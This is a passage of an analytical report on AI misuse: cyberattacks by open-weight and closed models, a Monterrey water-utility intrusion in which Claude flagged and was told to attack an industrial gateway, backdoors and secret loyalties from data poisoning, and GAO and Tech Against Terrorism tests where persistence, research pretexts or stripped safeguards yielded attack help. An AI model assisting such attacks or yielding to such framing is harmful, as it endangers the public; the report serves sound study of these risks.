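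A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten would be enough for an attacker, such as an extortionist, who doesn't mind which victim they hit. If the model attacked 30 equally weak networks and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. A terrorist who wanted to hit one particular organisation would have only a 10% chance on the first attempt, and probably much less if anyone was watching the network.

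### What the open–closed gap amounts to

Open-weight models kept improving after that test. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained further in cyber skills. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of detecting software flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was much weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on the Chrome flaws against 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 therefore lagged in the skill that mainly helps attackers, whereas finding flaws is just as useful to defenders.

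Z.ai delayed publishing the model's files for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A large software company could fix some flaws in that time, but a small water utility might not hear about them.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, so it is also the model behind the gap of six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated in October 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured models by how long people would need for the hacking tasks that the models could complete. This length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, reaching roughly three hours in early 2026, and open models were about 5.7 months behind. On those figures, the best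 open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could.

Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox browser after Firefox's developers had published security fixes but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Many lone attackers could afford that, although breaking into a browser doesn't by itself injure anyone. The result gives software makers a strong reason to deliver fixes faster.

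### Removing cyberattack material from training

Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training but kept general programming skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

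The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so people who wanted a slightly better hacking assistant had an alternative.

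Leaving material out of a model's training data has one advantage over training the model to refuse. People who download a model may be able to remove its refusals, but they would have to do extra training themselves to restore missing skills. However, someone who understands programming already understands much of hacking, and the two skills seem to overlap in models too, which probably explains why leaving the material out had such a limited effect.

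### From the office network to the machinery

Most of the real intrusions described so far reached office systems, which hold email, customer records and other data. To cause an explosion or contaminate a water supply, an attacker would usually have to reach the industrial control systems that run pumps, valves and generators. Careful operators separate these systems from the office network. An attacker who reached the control systems would still need to understand the plant well enough to do serious damage.

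*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, describes an attempt to cross that boundary with AI's help. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from several Mexican government organisations. In January, the attacker broke into the office network of Monterrey's water and drainage utility.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the attacker then told Claude to attack the server. The attempt failed because the utility had decent passwords, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker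 got through.

AI made this attack easier by writing and improving tools in hours rather than the usual days or weeks, and by recognising a target that the attacker might have overlooked. But Dragos found that the methods were already public and that the models offered no new abilities specific to industrial systems. Dragos has not seen AI agents disrupt infrastructure in any of its real investigations, and thinks some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. The company sells protection for such systems, so it has little commercial reason to play down the danger.

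The Monterrey case does not show what Claude could have done on the other side of the boundary. In an experiment at PNNL, a US national laboratory, researchers had Claude imitate attacks on a working model of a water treatment plant to help defenders prepare. Anthropic reports the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. But the researchers had given Claude tools built for the task, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could do against an unfamiliar plant. Still, it suggests that the need for specialist expertise will not protect industrial systems indefinitely.

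Attackers may also be able to reach some physical equipment without entering a plant. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals broke into an energy company and claimed that they could control the electric-vehicle chargers in its customers' homes. Anthropic presents this only as their claim, but if it was true, an ordinary intrusion into a company gave them some control over equipment in many homes. Locking a hospital out of its records could also endanger patients without any use of industrial controls. An attacker who only wants to cut off electricity can do so without a computer, as the arsonists who burned power cables in Berlin did.

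### Why terrorists have rarely tried

Warnings about cyberterrorism continued after President Obama's in 2009. Counter Extremism Project's *The Cyber Terrorism Risk* quotes a former FBI director's warning about the Islamic State: "Destructive malware is a bomb, and terrorists want bombs." Yet *Cyber Capabilities of Terrorist Organizations* (2026) still finds no verifiable destructive attack by terrorists on industrial controls. It also reports that terrorists rarely carry out even simpler operations, such as defacing websites, knocking them offline or leaking data.

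Difficulty is part of the explanation. Jacobsen (2022), in *Cyberterrorism*, argues that a destructive cyberattack is harder to develop than a conventional attack and less certain to cause harm. Cyberattacks also rarely produce spectacular images, which matter to people who want to frighten a wide audience. AI can reduce the difficulty, and perhaps some of the uncertainty, but a computer failure will still usually look less frightening than a bombing.

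Jacobsen adds that a cyberattack could cause fear while being far easier to carry out than an imagined "cyber 9/11". If so, some frightening attacks were probably already within terrorists' reach, and lack of skill can't fully explain why they have done so little. That weakens the forecast that terrorists will turn to cyberattacks as soon as AI makes them easy.

Some practitioners are more worried. At a panel summarised in HSToday's *Counterterrorism 2026*, speakers argued that AI and cyber tools give individuals and small groups capabilities that only states once had. The cases that Anthropic disrupted support this claim about capability, but they provide less evidence about intent, which differs greatly between the main kinds of attacker.

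| Attacker | Usual motive | Skill and resources | What discourages destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Spying, military advantage, sabotage | High | Retaliation and diplomatic costs |
| Criminals | Money | Mixed | Theft and extortion pay better |
| Terrorists | Fear and political change | Usually low | Uncertain results, little spectacle, simpler weapons to hand |

AI makes states, criminals and terrorists more skilled but changes their motives very little. States can already carry out destructive attacks and mostly choose not to. Criminals gain a great deal from AI, but they want their victims to stay in business and pay. Terrorists have the fewest reasons for restraint, so an increase in their skill could matter more than the same increase among criminals. This is the best argument for taking the threat seriously despite the thin record. The unknown attacker in Monterrey, who knew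 almost nothing about industrial systems, went looking for data and ended up trying to reach a city's water controls. Someone who wanted to harm that city might have kept trying for longer.

*Cyber Capabilities of Terrorist Organizations* considers three ways terrorists could improve their cyber capabilities: buying services from criminals, experimenting with AI, or gaining a skilled individual who has been radicalised. It calls such an improvement possible but not imminent. The first result would probably be disruption to a poorly protected organisation's office systems, since AI agents have already succeeded against such targets. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI raised the risk in seven of nine kinds of cyberattack, but it measured economic damage, which is a poor guide to what terrorists want.

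### AI-assisted defence

Defenders use the same models. eWeek reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from its investigation into the 2025 espionage. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

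Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and the organisations slowest to install fixes are often those with the fewest staff. AI may therefore help large technology companies more than hospitals, councils and water utilities, at least at first. Ordinary precautions could still help these organisations a lot. Good passwords were enough to stop the attack on Monterrey's industrial gateway, even though the attacker had two advanced AI systems.

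Dragos doubts that keeping attackers out will still be enough as models improve. It wants operators to monitor their industrial networks too, so that they can detect and respond to intruders who get past the first defences. AI shortens the time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt to attack the machinery, so an operator who checks for intruders once a week may find them too late.

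### Tampering with AI systems

As people rely more on AI, attackers have more reason to corrupt the AI systems themselves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might show a consistent political bias, or it might have a "backdoor" and behave normally until a particular signal triggers harmful behaviour. In the most serious case, it would have a "secret loyalty" and scheme on the attacker's behalf without needing a signal. Banerjee and Aarne think that today's models lack the abilities for secret loyalties but could soon acquire them.

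Developers find sabotage and political bias fairly easy to detect, because the model repeatedly performs badly or gives slanted answers. A backdoor is harder to find, since testers may never use the signal that triggers it. The main way to create one is to corrupt the model's training data. Some of that data comes from the public internet, so an outsider can attempt this. However, the outsider won't know whether the developer will filter out the corrupted material or whether it will have the intended effect.

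Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to carry out such attacks. They judge terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to attempt one, but less likely than states to succeed. In their view, terrorists' small budgets and limited skills would restrict them to crude tampering with public data, which developers can detect and counter more easily. A company employee with a grievance could do more, because insiders can see how the filters work and reach data that outsiders can't. They rank ordinary criminals below all three groups, because tampering brings in much less money than theft or ransom.

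The judgement about terrorists' chances of success is easier to accept than "moderately likely", which has no number or date. Banerjee and Aarne give two plausible motives, spreading a group's ideology through a widely used chatbot and making American military drones malfunction. But in their example of a real attack, a security researcher weakened the safeguards of a DeepSeek model in 2025. He worked alone, so tampering doesn't always take an organisation, but he may have had skills that most terrorists lack.

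Hidden tampering also suits terrorists poorly, for the reasons Jacobsen gives. It is slow and uncertain, and it produces nothing to film. A backdoor works only while it stays secret, but terrorist groups usually want their audience to know what they have done. The far-right users who got a Microsoft chatbot to repeat racist slogans achieved something more visible with much less effort.

A group could also falsely claim to have corrupted a popular model. The developer would struggle to prove that no backdoor existed, and hospitals or government offices might stop using the model while experts searched for one. No terrorist group is publicly known to have tried this, but it would take far less skill than real tampering.

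## Tests of whether AI models help a would-be attacker

The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3's hacking skills switched off the safeguards on rival American models to find out what those models could do. Other testers leave the safeguards on and ask for help with terrorism, to see what help an ordinary user could get. A US government watchdog and Tech Against Terrorism both ran such tests in 2026, and both got answers they judged useful to an attacker.

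### Four covert tests by a government watchdog

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates government programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, after a request from Senator Maggie Hassan, its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, describes two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. The staff tried each scenario on two of the four platforms. All four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out the attack, each in less than 12 hours.

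Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators still got what they were after every time. GAO later discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company's representatives said that a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less dangerous. By that account, practically all of the responses were safe, yet GAO still obtained an attack plan. A company could therefore report that its service handles almost all prompts safely even though the safeguards fail against someone who keeps trying.

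GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert commanded the bomb squad of a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Their confirmation is an important strength of the tests, because chatbots often give fluent answers that are wrong. But an expert who calls a plan viable is judging whether it would work if followed competently, and a frightened novice might not follow it competently.

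GAO also ran the test only once on each platform, so a single failure is weak evidence about any one company. A platform whose safeguards failed in just one such test out of ten would still have had a 10% chance of failing GAO's test. The four failures together are stronger evidence. If all the platforms had the same failure rate and the tests were independent, that rate would have to be at least 47% for the chance of four failures out of four to reach 5%. Skilled and persistent testers could therefore probably get past the platforms' safeguards about half the time or more in spring 2026.

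GAO assigned each platform to a scenario at random and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results cannot be used to rank the platforms. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models, and the test design supports that objection because GAO tested each platform only once, on a single scenario.

### How the companies and GAO interpreted the results

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. They generally pointed to their existing policies, and noted that models make mistakes and that the technology cannot stop every harmful use. Anthropic said it assumes that "any single protection can be defeated", and so uses several layers of safeguards. That approach is sensible, but GAO got its plans despite whatever layers the four companies had that spring.

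The covert method tested those layers more fairly than an experiment on a model alone would have, because the companies' account monitoring was running too. But a real plotter whose account was suspended might give up for fear that the company had called the police, a fear that would not stop GAO's investigators from carrying on with the test.

Walsh said the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The tests support that claim well. Hassan went further, saying that unless Congress acts, someone will eventually use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Critics of the UN's guidance on terrorism and AI objected to the same inference, from what a technology permits to what terrorists will certainly do. GAO tested the technology and had no evidence about how many people want to use it this way.

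ABC News also mentions Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure that users in Yemen had tried to use its model to build missiles and had failed.

### A benchmark for terrorism

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, on terrorist and extremist misuse. Researchers first drew up a taxonomy of 152 ways people could misuse AI for terrorism (151 in the press release), then wrote questions for 26 of them. They put these questions to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, from American, Chinese, French, Canadian and Emirati developers, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

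The test was much easier for the models than GAO's. Each question stood alone and was in English, and the testers did not follow up, try again after a refusal or attempt to get round the safeguards. Even so, about a third of the responses gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

To estimate what a competent person might find in a similar time, the testers had an automated system run equivalent searches. Graders then judged what the model's answer added to the results. This comparison is valuable because many tests count any answer to a dangerous question as a failure, even if the same answer is in an encyclopedia. But it depends heavily on how good the automated searcher was. The benchmark exaggerates the models' contribution if the searcher missed pages that a determined person would have found, and understates it if the searcher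 did better than a real novice would. The comparison also left out books and knowledgeable friends, both of which attackers can consult.

The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15% of cases, they began by refusing or warning the user and then supplied the material anyway. A rushed grader, or a program that looks for an apology in the first line, could easily record these answers as refusals. About a third of all responses were useful, which leaves roughly one in ten that answered the request without giving much help.

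### Uneven refusals

How often the models refused depended a great deal on the subject.

| Subject of the request | How the models responded | How much advice might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | Refused about 80% of the time | A good deal for a novice, who still needs materials and practice |
| Improvised chemical weapons | Refused only about a third of the time | A good deal, for the same reasons |
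| Getting firearms | Refused only about a third of the time | Depends on local law and the person's contacts |
| Knives and other edged weapons | Refused only about a third of the time | Little, because such attacks need little knowledge |
| Avoiding detection, and planning with AI agents | Complied about two-thirds of the time | Potentially a good deal, in many kinds of attack |

These figures are relevant to Heath's complaint that AI companies neglect ordinary terrorism. The everyday content rules meant to cover knife attacks stopped only about one in three requests about them. The low figure for improvised chemical weapons is harder to excuse, because advice could help an attacker more there. The developers seem to have trained their models to refuse mainly requests about the most recognisable dangers. Tech Against Terrorism wants them to extend that training to the rest.

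The results for each model on each type of misuse are less certain than the overall results. The nearly 2,500 responses cover 27 models and 26 types of misuse, an average of between three and four responses per model for each type. That is enough to show a pattern across all the models, but not to conclude that one is safe on firearms and another is not.

### What users say about themselves

The testers also varied the user's stated reason for the request while keeping the technical content the same. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated an intention to cause harm, and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

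The first figure is surprisingly high, because it means the models helped about one in six users who had openly announced a harmful purpose. A developer should be able to fix most of those cases. The second figure reflects a harder problem, because many people who ask about weapons really are researchers, and a model cannot check. A model that ignored the stated reason would have to turn away honest users or help dishonest ones. Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question was "currently beyond this technology". People can't reliably do it from one typed message either, and Blazakis had the same difficulty with fundraising leaflets for charities that might be fronts.

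A developer could bar a public chatbot from giving anyone detailed instructions for a mass-casualty weapon, whatever their reason, and give verified researchers access another way. The same rule would not work for questions about knives, because cooks and novelists ask them too.

### Which models did best

Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral did worst among those with their safeguards intact. Open-weight models appeared near both ends of the ranking, so the developer's choices seem to have mattered more than whether the model was open.

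GAO nevertheless got an attack plan from Claude. The two findings are compatible, because the other test measured the response to a single blunt question, while GAO spent hours on its attempt.

The ranking of open-weight models also holds only while their safeguards remain in place. Two of the 27 models were copies whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving them out would lower the overall average from a third to about 28%, assuming that all their compliant answers counted as usable help and that every model faced the same number of questions.

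### A third of responses, or three in five models

In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism had run a larger round of testing, with more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, and that three in five models had failed. Kitson (2026) reported the same 60% result under a more dramatic headline, *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. Someone who remembered "a third" from July might conclude that AI had become almost twice as dangerous in three months.

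The July figure is a share of answers, while the October figure is a share of models. In October, a model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

| Figure | What the testers counted | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | Nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models | The answer gave usable help beyond an easy web search |
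| 57% | The same responses | The model fully refused |
| Three in five, or "almost two-thirds" | More than 130 models | The model gave at least one complete answer on a mass-casualty subject, or scored below 90 |
| Four out of four | Four commercial platforms, tested once each | GAO obtained a plan that experts judged viable |

If one bad answer is enough to fail a test, many models can fail even if they nearly always refuse. Suppose a hypothetical model faces 100 questions about mass-casualty attacks and has a 1% chance of answering each one fully. Its chance of fully answering none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of such models would fail. The failure rate would rise if the testers asked more questions.

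The strict rule is still defensible for the most dangerous subjects, since an attacker who gets one complete answer may not need another. But it is a poor way to compare the October results with the July ones, or to tell the public how often a chatbot will help a terrorist.

The October sample included models stripped of their safeguards, all of which failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The overall failure rate therefore depends partly on how many altered models the testers included, so comparing one model before and after alteration is more informative than the headline figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 after its safeguards were removed. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the altered version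 answered in detail.

Such copies are easy to find. The Express Tribune reports that in late September the researchers counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Many may be versions of the same few models, and most people who download them probably have no violent purpose. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the researchers found no evidence that terrorists or extremists had used the models they tested, though private use would be hard to spot.

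Tech Against Terrorism wants independent safety benchmarks, safeguards that are harder to remove, and restrictions on distributing altered models. Hugging Face replied that it already moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said that it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses. The Llama result suggests that Meta's evaluation of the original model was sound, but that evaluation offers no protection once other people have altered the model.

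### From a willing model to an attack

These tests mainly measure whether a model answers requests that it should refuse. A model that answers may still be wrong. In the benchmark, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond the public material found by the search, and nine gave practical instructions that the graders considered accurate. The other 12 models gave no answers that went beyond that material, but some of them may have lacked the knowledge rather than refused. Developers need to know which models refused and which lacked the knowledge, because a model that lacks the knowledge could become dangerous with its next upgrade, whereas one that reliably refuses might not.

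Accurate advice is far from enough for a successful attack, as ISWAP's motorcycle riders found. Tests that end when the text appears on the screen can't measure what the person does next, so they don't show that a third of would-be terrorists who asked a chatbot would succeed, or even become more dangerous.

The results also depend heavily on who grades the answers. A confident answer may impress a grader who knows little about explosives, even if an expert would recognise it as useless. GAO could consult a bomb squad commander because it had only four plans to check, but nobody could give 2,500 answers that much attention. The public could trust the benchmark's results more if several specialists independently graded the same sample of answers and the organisation published how often they agreed.

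Another problem with the July benchmark is that every request in it was harmful, so a model that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Hospitals, police trainers, journalists and novelists would find such a model useless, and some would switch to one with weaker safeguards. Adding plainly legitimate questions with similar vocabulary would show whether a cautious model can distinguish them from harmful ones or refuses both.

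Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in how developers respond, because it offers to help them build its taxonomy into their own tests. But it paid for the benchmark with its own money and did not depend on any developer's goodwill.

### Single questions and long conversations

The organisation describes its July figures as deliberately conservative and argues that the real risk is higher. GAO's tests confirm this for a person who keeps trying, but it is less clear for the public as a whole. The average gives an obscure downloadable model the same weight as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and only four of the 27 models were closed. If most would-be attackers use a few popular chatbots, the figures for those chatbots would be a better guide than the average.

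Long conversations can also make safeguards more effective. A company can learn almost nothing about a user's intent from one question about chemistry, but twenty questions over a week may reveal it, as Chail's messages did. Tests that use only single questions therefore can't measure either the extra help a user might get from a long conversation or the extra chances to detect misuse.

Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The benchmark uses AI to simulate whole conversations, including ones in which the user glorifies terrorist attacks. It could help researchers learn whether chatbots encourage people who are already drifting towards violence, which they cannot learn by counting refusals of technical questions. Simulated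 extremists may not talk like real ones, though, so the designers would need to compare the simulated conversations with chat logs that police have recovered.

### Results that go out of date

Companies replace their models every few months and adjust their safeguards even more often. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a study in 2024 that used 2,250 prompts, close to the number in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot. Far more capable chatbots have since replaced the ones it tested, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. GAO's results are also becoming outdated if, as the four companies say, their safeguards have improved since the spring. Confirming that would require repeating the tests.

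Test results for open-weight models stay valid longer because developers cannot withdraw the models after releasing them. The altered Llama's score of 3 will remain accurate for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the file.

### The objection that the information is public

A common objection to all these tests is that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. OpenAI made this point about the Las Vegas explosion. GAO concedes that the information its staff obtained "wasn't new", but the platforms assembled it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

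If that is all chatbots do, the case for strict refusals is weaker than the headlines suggest. A refusal would delay a patient attacker somewhat, and would deny a student or a crime writer an answer they could have found in a library. It would also be odd to hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than the websites it was trained on.

The objection shows that these models are not revealing secrets, but they can still help an attacker. Public information about weapons is scattered, and much of it is wrong. A person has to find it, discard the errors, notice what is missing and adapt the rest to their own circumstances. A chatbot can do much of that work for them. Unlike a search engine, it can also encourage the user, as Chail's chatbot did.

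GAO found that the information was not new, while Tech Against Terrorism found that a third of answers went beyond a web search. These findings differ mostly because of how they define uplift. Tech Against Terrorism compared each answer with what a search easily finds, so public material that is hard to locate can still count as uplift. GAO made the narrower point that the material already existed.

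How much the saved time matters depends on the attacker. The quickest planners in the American records never spent months on research, so a chatbot could have saved them only days. For people who plan for most of a year, saving several weeks could leave less time for a relative or an informant to notice the plot.

GAO's estimate of "weeks or months" could be too high or too low. Trials with human participants can test it by, for example, timing one team that has a chatbot and another that has only a search engine. They can also include some of the practical work that text-based tests leave out.

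## Biological and chemical weapons: trials with people and past programmes

Aum Shinrikyo had more money, time and scientific training than most people who might ask a chatbot about a biological weapon, yet its biological attacks are not known to have injured anyone. Its failure suggests information is only one of several things an attacker needs. The largest trial of AI's help to novices in a real laboratory supports that view, but the participants used models from mid-2025, and Anthropic now treats its newer models as able to help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

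### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to win influence through elections, and worked on biological weapons first. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* describes how members made a large quantity of toxin and sprayed it from trucks near the Imperial Palace, Japan's parliament and US military bases. Their methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had moved on to anthrax. When it released spores over a neighbourhood in 1993, some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people fell ill.

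The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The toll was terrible, but small for an attack on a crowded subway by a programme that had cost tens of millions of dollars. The cult attacked in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

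Much of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on insiders' accounts. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that some of these insiders were on death row, and that earlier writers had concentrated on the sarin attacks or the cult's strange beliefs and largely neglected the biological failures. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the two programmes when he presented the research. He said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied viruses, which was poor preparation for growing bacteria.

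The US commission on the September 11 attacks found that al-Qaeda's leaders in Afghanistan wanted a scientist to take over their biological weapons programme and recruited Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American degree. In 2001 he spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. The American-led invasion that autumn ended al-Qaeda's sanctuary there, and the Malaysian authorities arrested Sufaat in December. Nobody knows whether he would have succeeded with a few more years.

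According to Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, Aum's programme and the anthrax letters of 2001 are the only two known non-state efforts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. The letters, posted to American news organisations and politicians, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, although a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, one trained insider working alone killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum, a wealthy cult, did.

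Aum's attack also led several senior public figures and political scientists to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). About 25 years later, no such attack had happened. The forecasters had paid a lot of attention to what terrorists might want and too little to how hard such an attack would be to carry out.

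### Four barriers

An attacker has to want a biological or chemical weapon, obtain the materials, produce a weapon that works, and use it effectively. The table compares what happened to Aum and al-Qaeda at each step with what AI might change.

| Barrier | Aum and al-Qaeda | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Both groups wanted to kill large numbers of people | Little, although a chatbot could encourage someone or make the project seem feasible |
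| Acquisition | Aum had money and front companies, but its anthrax appears to have been a harmless vaccine strain | It could explain what a person needs, but it cannot supply it |
| Production | Aum failed repeatedly in biology and did better in chemistry. Al-Qaeda lost its laboratory | It could explain procedures and help to work out why one failed |
| Use | Aum's biological attacks had no effect on people, and its sarin killed far fewer than it might have | It could help with planning, but realistic tests would still risk exposure |

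A group must get past every barrier, so AI's effect depends on how many of them it lowers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a determined group has a one-in-five chance of getting past each of the last three barriers. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If AI doubled the chance at the production stage alone, the total would rise to 1.6%, and if it doubled the chance at all three, the total would rise to 6.4%.

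Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum, which had the money to continue and leaders who wouldn't give up. A lone attacker with a few hundred dollars might stop after the first contaminated batch, and good advice could make the most difference at that point.

### How long tacit knowledge takes to acquire

Danzig's "hands-on feel" is a form of tacit knowledge. Specialists use the term for several things, and *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three. The first is expert judgement that a person could write down but usually hasn't. The second is muscle memory, which is hard to put into words. The third belongs to a team whose members have learned to work together.

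Jia and her colleagues at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, rank laboratory skills by how long a newcomer needs to acquire them. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common fault, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, and that biosecurity specialists therefore rely too much on would-be attackers' inexperience.

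Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of those students had teachers, working equipment and suppliers willing to sell to them. An attacker working in secret would lack some or all of these, and Aum's biologists failed over several years despite having a good deal of equipment. Jia and colleagues would presumably reply that Aum chose its projects badly, and one failure can't settle the matter.

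### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' filters for dangerous biology were off, so the AI group could get more help than the public.

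Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone, with harmless material, on five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

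The trial's three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the last one in DNA assembly.

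Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

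### What the trial can rule out

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out an effect. Going by the main result alone, the true success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected.

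The researchers combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists, but they don't show whether AI helped modestly or not at all.

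Most forecasters had expected higher figures. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, perhaps because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work was to learn. The superforecasters, who have good general forecasting records, came closest with 8% and 16%.

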